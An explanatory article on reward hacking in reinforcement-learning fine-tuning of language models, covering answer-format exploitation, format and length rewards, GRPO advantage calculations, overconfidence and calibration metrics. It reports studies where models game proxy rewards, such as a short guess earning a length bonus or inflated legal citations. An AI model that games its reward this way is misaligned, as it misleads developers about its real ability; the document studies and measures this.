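# Reward hacking through output format and overconfidence in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

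## How reinforcement learning scores a model's answers

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it to fine-tune language models, which means training them further after they have learned to write from a large body of text. When a computer can check the answer to a question, as in mathematics or programming, a program can assign the reward without a human judge. This training has made models much better at such questions. Researchers have also found two side effects. Without answering any better, a model can earn a higher score by changing where or how it writes an answer, and it can sound more confident than its accuracy warrants.

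A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared replies from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with those from a version that another group had trained further by reinforcement learning. One question, from the multiple-choice science set ARC-Challenge, asked for a girl's average running speed. Both models answered correctly, but the original ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," while the trained model ended by writing the letter B inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around a final result. A scoring program that looks only in the box marks the first reply wrong and the second right. Over 500 questions, that program measures a 30.6-point gain in accuracy from training, while a program that accepts an answer in either place measures a 9.8-point gain on the same outputs.

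In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the same original model on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. They rewarded it for correct answers and for following a prescribed format, but not for judging its own accuracy well. After training, they had it state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. It answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 37 points, as it would be if the model stated 100% every time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model was already overconfident before training, when it got 39.7% right and had a gap of 53 points. This case therefore shows that overconfidence can persist despite a large gain in accuracy, but not that reinforcement learning causes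 it.

### The training loop

Training on checkable answers repeats five steps.

1. The model writes several responses to one question. Sampling involves chance, so the responses differ.
2. A program, the answer extractor, finds the final answer in the text of each response.
3. A verifier compares that answer with a reference answer. For computer code, it runs the code against a set of tests instead.
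4. Each response earns a reward that depends on the verdict.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that better-paid responses become more likely and worse-paid ones less likely.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses over the whole run. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

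The usual name for this method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In its plainest form the reward is binary:

R = 1 if the extracted answer matches the reference, and R = 0 otherwise.

A binary reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a careful derivation, and it gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. An answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, so guessing always scores higher on average than abstaining. Damani and colleagues make this one of their main objections to the binary reward.

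Under that definition, the reward also depends on extracting the answer. If the extractor finds no answer, the response earns 0 however good it is. If the model writes "0.5" where the reference has "1/2", a verifier that compares strings may reject a correct answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, identifies four places where errors enter the training loop: the reference answers, answer extraction and verifier set-up, the verifier itself, and any access that lets the model alter its own grading.

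Developers reduce extraction failures by telling the model where to put things, and often by paying it to comply. DeepSeek asked for final answers to mathematics problems in a fixed form, such as a box. It also added a format reward, which the model earned by enclosing its reasoning in a pair of tags. The total was the sum of the two, with equal weight:

R = R(accuracy) + R(format).

A response earns the format term only if it uses the tags correctly, whether or not the answer between them is right. Models learn this kind of requirement quickly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, notes that in one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, the format reward typically reached its maximum within about 60 steps. It adds that no rigorous comparison had yet shown that the format reward helps.

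### From rewards to updates

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret by itself because nearly every response earns it on an easy question and few do on a hard one. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline. A response's advantage is the difference between its reward and the baseline. The sign of the advantage determines whether the algorithm makes the response more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

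Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the other responses to the same question. ("Policy" is the technical term for the model as a chooser of outputs.) If response i earned the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where m is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

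Suppose the model writes four responses and only the first is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The right response lies 0.75 above it and each wrong response 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, and its square root is about 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The four advantages add up to zero, as they always do in this scheme. If all four responses had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the question would have taught the model nothing. (Dividing by the standard deviation has consequences for hard and easy questions that need a closer mathematical look.)

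GRPO then updates the model to increase an average over the group of responses. Each response contributes its advantage multiplied by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. A cap on that ratio limits how far a single update can move the model, and many versions add a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage. The algorithm has no information about which tokens made the answer right. If the successful response used a box or called the result obvious, those tokens get +1.73 along with the algebra. A feature that doesn't affect the reward will appear in failures as often as in successes, so the updates to it should mostly cancel over many groups. The updates add up if the feature does affect the reward, as the box does when the extractor reads only boxed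 text.

The calculation also doesn't depend on where a reward came from. If four answers are all wrong but one has its reasoning in the proper tags, a format reward of 1 makes the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 again, and that wrong answer gets +1.73. Once the model uses the tags every time, the format reward adds the same amount to every response, so subtracting the mean removes it and only correctness affects the result. This is the harmless case, and presumably the one developers expect when they add a format reward.

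Other algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, uses a second network, typically about as large as the model, that learns to predict the reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation, which would give +1 and −0.33 in the example above. With any of these algorithms, a reward model trained on preferences can replace the verifier. People or other models compare pairs of responses, a network learns to predict which one they prefer, and its score serves as the reward.

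In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, an alternative to PPO that needs less computing power, but still scored answers with a learned reward model. In November 2024, *Tulu 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the term RLVR and replaced the reward model with a checking function, but trained with PPO. DeepSeek-R1 combined GRPO with checkable rewards in January 2025. Gupta and Joshi credit it with making the approach popular and report that most open reasoning models now use it.

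### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Developers want answers that are correct, soundly reasoned, readable, and honest about uncertainty. Training rewards something narrower that a program can compute, called a proxy reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without a matching improvement in the quality it stands for.

DeepSeek chose rules over a learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had observed that learned models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. It did use reward models for general questions, which no rule can grade, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. Rules are harder to exploit than learned models, but they are still proxies, and Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

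In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) give an example in which neither part of the reward is faulty. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 200 tokens. One problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, which is 4. A model trained only for correctness solved it in 205 tokens. The model trained on the sum of the two rewards wrote only a boxed 1, which took eight tokens. The correct solution earns 1 for correctness and 0 for length, while the wrong guess earns 0 for correctness and 1 for length, so both total 1. A short guess always earns at least 1, but a solution that runs over the limit earns 1 only if its answer is correct.

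Li and colleagues use a formal definition from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. Write J(π) for the average proxy reward of a model π, and J*(π) for its average true reward, the one its designers care about. The proxy is hackable if there are two possible models, π and π′, for which

J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress but lowers the true quality. This definition is stricter than the everyday sense of reward hacking, which doesn't require that drop. The eight-token guess meets the stricter definition. A model that gives the same answers as before but puts them in a box does not, because its answers are no worse. It still counts as reward hacking in the looser sense if the higher score is mistaken for better answers.

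A surface feature is a property of how a response looks that does not itself make the answer right, such as its length, its tags, an answer box, or technical vocabulary. Surface features can be useful. An answer box, for example, makes it easier to grade thousands of answers by machine. But surface features are usually much easier to learn than mathematics, so when both raise the score, an observer cannot tell from a rising score which one the model has learned.

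### Three kinds of confidence

Confidence is the probability that an answer is right, as estimated by or from the model that gave it. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Published results use "confidence" for different measurements, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three approaches.

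Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase the model writes, such as "90%". It takes little compute to produce, and anyone can read it. Token-based confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it generated. One common version multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, and another averages the probabilities of only the tokens in the answer. Consistency-based confidence is measured by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, which requires generating a new response each time.

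A model's confidence can help separate right answers from wrong ones and still be too high overall. In the HotpotQA experiment, the trained model's stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The average probability of its answer tokens did so moderately well, and was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 72% of the time. Yet the model was almost as overconfident by this measure as by its stated confidence, with a gap of 36 points against 37. According to Damani and colleagues, the token probabilities are inflated because the model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, which makes the answer tokens nearly certain by the time it writes them.

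### What the reward leaves out

Both side effects arise because the reward depends on a small part of the output, and training controls the rest only by accident. A correctness reward depends only on the extracted answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, write rewards as a pair of functions of the stated confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. For the binary reward, these functions are the constants 1 and 0, so a right answer earns 1 whether the model says it is 5% or 99% sure, and a wrong answer earns 0 in either case.

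Parts of the output that do not affect the reward can change in unintended ways during training. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero unconstrained, and the model began mixing English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. The company later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, accepting a slight loss in performance to make the reasoning more readable. A model can also exploit features that affect the reward but that nobody wanted to encourage, such as the position of an answer or the length of a response.

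Stated confidence seems to end up high rather than low largely because it starts high; drift alone does not explain the direction. A reward that ignores stated confidence does not push it down. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers from three models before any further reinforcement learning and found that stated confidence clustered on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. The form of the question also matters. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to choose a number.

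Reinforcement learning makes a high-reward response more likely by raising the probabilities of its tokens. Training for correctness can therefore directly increase confidence measured from those probabilities, even though the reward contains no term for confidence.

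## How format exploitation and overconfidence are measured

Measures of calibration compare confidence with accuracy, because higher confidence after training is overconfidence only if accuracy has not risen as much. Since a single answer is either right or wrong, the comparison needs groups of answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and sorts the answers into them by confidence. For each bin m, the procedure computes acc(m), the share of answers that are right, and conf(m), the average confidence of all answers in the bin.

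A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers. A histogram of the confidences, printed with the diagram, shows these counts.

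Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. If bin m holds nₘ of the N answers, then

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|,

where the sum runs over all bins. Positive calibration error, or PCE, is the same sum restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

PCE = Σ (nₘ / N) × (conf(m) − acc(m)), over bins with conf(m) > acc(m).

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each confidence qᵢ with the outcome aᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

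Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (qᵢ − aᵢ)².

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidences. Pair every right answer with every wrong one. Then

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence + half the ties) / (all pairs).

A value of 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every incorrect one, and random confidence scores would give a value of about 0.5.

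### A worked example

Suppose a model answers ten questions, stating a confidence of 0.9 on five and 0.6 on the other five, and gets three right in each group. Accuracy is 0.6 in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group forms a bin with half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

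The Brier score averages the squared errors. At 0.9 confidence, the squared error is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one. At 0.6, these are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.85, so the score over ten answers is 0.285.

The six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in six pairs and the lower in six, and the other 12 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5, which means that right answers are no more likely than wrong ones to have the higher confidence.

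The table compares this model with three others that also get six of the ten right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | PCE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five (three right), 0.6 on five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 on the six right, 0.9 on the four wrong | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.324 | 1 |
| 1.0 on all ten | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

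A model that always states 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection to ECE, noting that random guesses between two options, each with 50% confidence, are perfectly calibrated. A model that states 1.0 when right and 0.9 when wrong has the opposite fault. Checking every answer below 0.95 would catch all its errors, but the answers it gives with 90% confidence are never right.

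The Brier score reflects both faults. When all the answers in a group share one confidence c and have accuracy a, the group's Brier score is

(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is small when nearly all answers in the group are right or nearly all are wrong, as happens when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the first row of the table, the calibration gap contributes 0.045 and the second term 0.24. Readers cannot tell from the sum alone which fault a model has. The sum also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that always states its exact average accuracy as its confidence scores 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%.

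### How ECE can fall while overconfidence stays

A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. If training raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although the model still expresses complete certainty in every wrong answer. At 97% accuracy, its ECE would be 0.03, which looks excellent. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

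The HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues comes close to this case. After training, the model's ECE and Brier score both equaled its error rate, as in the last row of the table. Before training, the model was right 39.7% of the time and its ECE was 53 points. ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, so average confidence before training was at most about 93%. Average confidence therefore seems to have risen during training, even though ECE improved by 16 points.

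Ma and colleagues report PCE because ECE can fall trivially as accuracy improves, but PCE can fall the same way. PCE excludes underconfident bins, so it equals ECE for a model that is overconfident in every bin, and both fall when accuracy rises. A simpler check is to report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. If the average on wrong answers is 99% before and after training, the model has not learned to express doubt, even if ECE fell.

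### Bins and small samples

The choice of bins can change ECE considerably. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Because so many answers share values such as 90, 95 and 100, moving a bin boundary slightly can put a large share of them in a different bin. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the same outputs from GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, the ECE was 0.051.

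Wide bins can hide miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 90% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.90 and are right 82% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.86, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though confidence in each half is off by 8 percentage points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancellation and sampling error as drawbacks of binning.

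Sampling error, by contrast, raises ECE. If a model states 0.6 confidence on ten answers and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, the observed accuracy will still differ from 0.6 by 0.12 on average. With 1,000 answers, the average difference shrinks to about 0.012. ECE takes absolute values, so these differences add up across bins instead of canceling. A sample as small as the ten-question example above can therefore establish little. A model that is right 90% of the time when it states 0.9 confidence would still get three or fewer out of five such answers right about 8% of the time.

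Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They generated outputs from a perfectly calibrated model, drew samples of 200, and computed the calibration error with 15 bins of equal width, the most common choice. The estimates were systematically well above the true value of zero. They found the bias most severe for perfectly calibrated models. Since a successful calibration reward brings a model close to perfect calibration, part of the error that remains after training may be noise.

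*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a rule that the number of bins should be proportional to the cube root of the number of samples, so eight times as many answers justify only twice as many bins. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers. Their "sweep" method increases the number of bins as long as accuracy never drops from one bin to the bin with the next higher confidence. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for all its measurements of language models.

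ECE also refers to more than one formula. Tian and colleagues average the squared gaps, while Roelofs and colleagues take the square root of that average. In the worked example, these versions give 0.045 and 0.21, compared with 0.15 for the standard formula.

AUROC needs no bins, but it needs enough right and wrong answers to be estimated precisely. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, sampled ten responses to each of 1,000 questions in several factual datasets. The margin of error on the AUROC of Ministral-3-8B's stated confidence was 0.015 on TriviaQA, where the model got 66% right, and 0.040 on SimpleQA, where it got 6% right. Sampling more responses also doesn't add questions, so four responses to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME are still evidence about only 30 problems.

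### Which confidence, and where it is read

Token probabilities and stated confidence can lead to opposite conclusions about whether training made a model more overconfident. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Overconfidence, measured by PCE, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when computed from token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when computed from stated confidence. AUROC fell under both measures, from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence, so the loss of discrimination is the more consistent finding. Under the published formula, PCE cannot exceed ECE, but the trained model's token-based PCE was 0.362 and its ECE was 0.248. The computation must have differed from the formula, so comparing these PCE values with another study's would be unsafe.

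"The model's probability" can mean several things. Tian and colleagues found that when chat models trained on human preferences stated their confidence, it was often better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. For gpt-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for answer probability. But many of these models did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers estimated each answer's probability from how often it appeared in ten sampled responses. This measures consistency across samples, so the result does not show how stated confidence compares with token probabilities read directly.

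How well confidence predicts correctness also depends on where in the response it is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) computed confidence from how sharply a model's next-token predictions concentrated on a few tokens. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, confidence measured before the reasoning began predicted which problems the model would solve with an average AUROC of only 0.320, meaning that the model tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail. The same measure, averaged over each completed response, helped select correct answers. A majority vote among the most confident 10% of responses was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them.

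A high AUROC may also come mostly from separating easy questions from hard ones. Xi and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates confidence from a model's internal activations. Its AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower when they compared right and wrong answers only within the same question. The AUROC across all questions is suitable for deciding which questions to refer to an expert, but choosing among several answers to one question requires the within-question AUROC.

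### Readable answers and right answers

Measuring format exploitation requires splitting accuracy into two parts. The readable share is the proportion of responses in which the answer extractor finds an answer. Accuracy when readable is the proportion of those answers that are right. If unreadable responses count as wrong, then

overall accuracy = readable share × accuracy when readable.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for citations, legal vocabulary and length, but not for correctness, and then tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions. Before training, 90.0% of its answers were readable and 55.6% of those were correct, giving an overall accuracy of 50.0%. After training, 10.9% were readable and 65.7% of those were correct, giving 7.2%. The fall in the readable share accounts for the entire loss. On its own, it would have lowered overall accuracy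 to about 6%, while the change in accuracy among readable answers would have raised it to about 59%.

A study that dropped unreadable responses would have reported a ten-point improvement from the same data. Lyu counts them as wrong because an extractor that may skip items can raise its accuracy by skipping the hard ones. Accuracy when readable has the same weakness, because the questions a model answers readably after training may be easier than those it answered readably before. In the legal experiment, the figure of 0.657 is also based on about 35 answers, with a 95% interval from 49% to 79%. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy when readable fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but only five answers were readable after training. The data do not show whether the model kept its legal ability after training.

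The readable share also doesn't show why answers are missing. A model may put the answer somewhere the extractor doesn't check, decline to answer, or run out of space. The legal model's responses grew until they filled the 256-token limit, and its instructions put the answer last, where the limit would cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk could not separate a learned reluctance to answer from this truncation, and they suggest retesting the trained model with a higher limit. The readable share also depends on the extractor, so scoring the same outputs with a second one is a useful check.

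Stated confidence can also be unreadable. On NQ-open, another factual dataset, Xi and colleagues obtained a usable confidence from only 72.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses. They computed the model's calibration on those responses alone, so it could be better or worse on the rest.

### Proxy and true reward side by side

Researchers can detect when a proxy reward diverges from the intended quality by recording both throughout training while rewarding only the proxy. Measuring accuracy only before and after training does not show when this happens. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, a 2026 study of training on legal tasks, an auxiliary reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934 while the score on the task itself went from 0.667 to 0.669. Counts of surface features explained the difference. Citations per response rose from 3.18 to 12.46, and the model mentioned each correct, relevant statute 4.87 times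 on average, up from 1.21. The auxiliary reward was a ratio, so repeating good citations raised it by diluting the invented ones.

Sahoo and Shenk computed a true reward for every training response: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no readable answer. It had zero weight in the updates. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. They summarized the split in two ways. One was a rolling correlation between the rewards, which ended at −0.02. The other, which they call the regret gap, is

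(gain in proxy reward) − α × (gain in true reward),

where α converts true reward into proxy units and comes from the first tenth of training. The gap ended at about 1.1. Both summaries have limits. A correlation near zero means that the proxy is not tracking the true reward, but does not show that quality is falling. The regret gap relies on the two rewards moving together at the start, which they need not do.

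The choice of true reward matters just as much. If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an unreadable or missing one 0, a model that guesses at random averages zero, and so does one that never answers. The test results above imply that the true reward fell only from about 0.10 before training to 0.03 after it, although overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Recording the share of readable answers as well would have revealed the collapse.

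The true measure must also be independent of the training reward. If the same extractor is used to grade answers in both training and testing, a model that learns to satisfy it scores higher on both. Sahoo and Shenk's warning score, built largely from response length, rose along with the proxy it was supposed to check.

### What a study should report

To let readers tell better answers from better formatting, and better calibration from higher accuracy, a study needs to report at least the following, before and after training:

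- overall accuracy with unreadable responses counted as wrong, the readable share, accuracy when readable, and the share of responses that hit the length limit;
- the extraction rules, and the result under a second extractor;
- each part of the reward separately over the course of training, next to a measure of quality with no weight in the updates;
- the kind of confidence, the point in the response where the researchers read it, and the share of responses that supplied it;
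- average confidence on right and on wrong answers, with ECE, the Brier score and AUROC;
- a reliability diagram with the number of answers in each bin, the binning rule and the exact ECE formula;
- the number of distinct questions, and margins of error that treat repeated responses to one question as related.

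## What the mathematics of correctness rewards and group averages predicts

Some effects of training follow from the reward formula and the update rule alone, so researchers can predict them before they train a model. Five such predictions bear on format exploitation and overconfidence: an incentive to guess, a tendency to settle on one response, equal weight for small and large bonuses, a reduced penalty for long wrong answers, and a drift in forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

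### The incentive to guess

Under a binary reward, a guess never earns less than an abstention, and on average it earns slightly more even when it is unlikely to be right. GRPO can amplify this small difference. Suppose a model abstains in six of eight responses and guesses in the other two, and one guess is right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65, while the wrong guess and the six abstentions get −0.38 each. If both guesses had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero, so the abstentions would not have been penalized. The incentive to guess should therefore be stronger on multiple-choice questions, where blind guesses often succeed, than on questions about obscure facts.

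Rewarding correctness creates this incentive to commit to an answer. The legal reward that Sahoo and Shenk used had no term for correctness, so it did not create the same incentive.

A correctness reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence. If the model states its confidence after its answer, the updates to those words therefore average out to zero, so they neither correct existing overconfidence nor create more.

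Average confidence can still rise indirectly. Suppose that half of a model's responses to a question state 90% confidence and are right 60% of the time, while the other half state 60% and are right 40% of the time. Training for correctness favors the first kind. If the model comes to write only that kind, its average confidence rises from 75% to 90% and its accuracy from 50% to 60%, so the gap between them grows from 25 to 30 points. A proof by Ma and colleagues contains the general rule that if confidence and correctness are positively correlated, a step toward higher accuracy also raises average confidence. The rule holds exactly only for a model that can adjust the probability of each response separately, and it does not imply that the gap must grow. If the two kinds of response had been right 90% and 10% of the time, the same shift would have closed the gap.

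### Settling on one response

A model's expected correctness on a question is the sum of the probabilities it gives to the correct responses. Ma and colleagues state that, without a term that rewards variety, any model that maximizes this sum puts all its probability on a single correct response. They call this mode collapse.

The statement is too strong, because maximizing correctness allows collapse to a single response but doesn't require it. If a question has two correct responses, a model that always writes the first one scores 1, and so does a model that writes each of them half the time. The proof in the paper's appendix shows that every mixture of correct responses is optimal.

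Training may still move in that direction. Take the simplest model, with one adjustable score for each response, and let π₁ and π₂ be the probabilities of two correct responses. Each gradient step widens the difference between their scores in proportion to

(π₁ − π₂) × (share of responses that are still wrong).

The more common correct response increases its lead, but more slowly as the wrong responses disappear. A penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model also counters collapse, because the best model under that penalty keeps the correct responses in the same proportions as the reference model. Ma and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their experiments.

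A model that collapses onto a correct response is not overconfident, because it gives that response a probability near 1 and its accuracy on the question is also 1. If it had split evenly between two correct wordings before the collapse, each would have had a probability of 0.5, and the model would have been underconfident as measured by the probability of the whole response. Any harm must therefore come from questions that the model has not learned to answer.

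Ma and colleagues focus on questions the model wasn't trained on. A model's probabilities vary continuously with its numerical input, so a model that is nearly certain on a training question stays nearly certain on sufficiently similar inputs. The right answer, however, can change abruptly, for example when one number in a word problem changes. But continuity alone doesn't establish how similar an input must be. Text changes in whole tokens, so even the most similar different question may not be similar enough to guarantee that the model stays nearly certain.

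The argument for overconfidence is stronger for unlearnable questions. Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in some set apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always giving A earns 0.6, so maximizing the reward requires a single answer in this case. The probability of that answer and the agreement among repeated samples then both reach 100%, while accuracy stays at 60%. The model could still state a confidence of 60% without losing any reward, so this argument predicts overconfidence only in measures based on token probabilities or consistency.

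### How dividing by the spread magnifies small rewards

GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. Suppose four responses are all wrong and one earns a format bonus of 0.2. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the advantages are +1.73 for the formatted response and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if the bonus were 1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be +0.15 and −0.05, a fifth of what a reward of 1 would give. Setting the bonus at 0.2 therefore doesn't keep its effect small in this group.

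The formatting bonus has much less effect when correctness also varies. In a group with one response of each kind (right and formatted, right and unformatted, wrong and formatted, and wrong and unformatted), the rewards are 1.2, 1, 0.2 and 0, and the advantages are +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. Formatting raises the advantage by 0.39 here, compared with 2.31 in the group where every answer was wrong.

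A format bonus thus has the most influence when the answers in a group are all wrong or all right. Such groups are common. If a model solves a question 10% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight contain no right answer. *EFRame* (2025), a paper on a modified version of GRPO, describes the same problem with length rewards. When all the answers in a group are wrong, training rewards some merely for being short, and when all are right, it penalizes some merely for being long. The paper therefore uses binary rewards whenever possible.

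A simple format bonus stops affecting training once every response complies, but a reward that varies continuously, such as one for length or vocabulary, has no such endpoint. In a group of two wrong responses whose style scores differ by 0.01, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1.

With right-or-wrong rewards alone, dividing by the spread also gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions, because their rewards vary little. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. If p is the model's chance of solving a question, then for large groups GRPO acts as though it were maximizing 2 arcsin √p instead of p, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) discusses. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.1 and 10 at p = 0.01.

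The division narrows the difference in influence between hard questions and evenly balanced ones, but a hard question still has less total influence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than evenly balanced ones, which is true of the rare response in such a group. A single right answer among eight gets +2.65, while a right answer in an evenly split group gets +1. But the average size of the advantages is 0.66 in the first group and 1 in the second. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards maximizes a function that always increases with p, so solving every question every time remains the best outcome.

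### Why long wrong answers lose less

The original form of GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group, so a long response spreads its advantage over more tokens. If two wrong responses each have an advantage of −0.58, a 200-token response gets −0.0029 per token and an 800-token response gets −0.0007. Both become less likely, but the long one's probability falls less. Among right answers, the averaging favors short responses instead, because they gain more per token. The exact gradient of expected reward does not divide by length, so every token gets the full advantage of its response.

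Liu and colleagues identified this bias while examining DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose responses grew steadily longer during training. They argued that the averaging might account for part of this growth, which many readers had taken as a sign of developing reasoning. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes the divisions by response length and by standard deviation. In their experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer and did not reduce accuracy. Switching to another algorithm doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open implementations of PPO, and all of them divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not.

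The explanation implies that the extra length comes from training on wrong responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this with a different training method that has a similar bias. The version trained on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than the version trained only on right ones.

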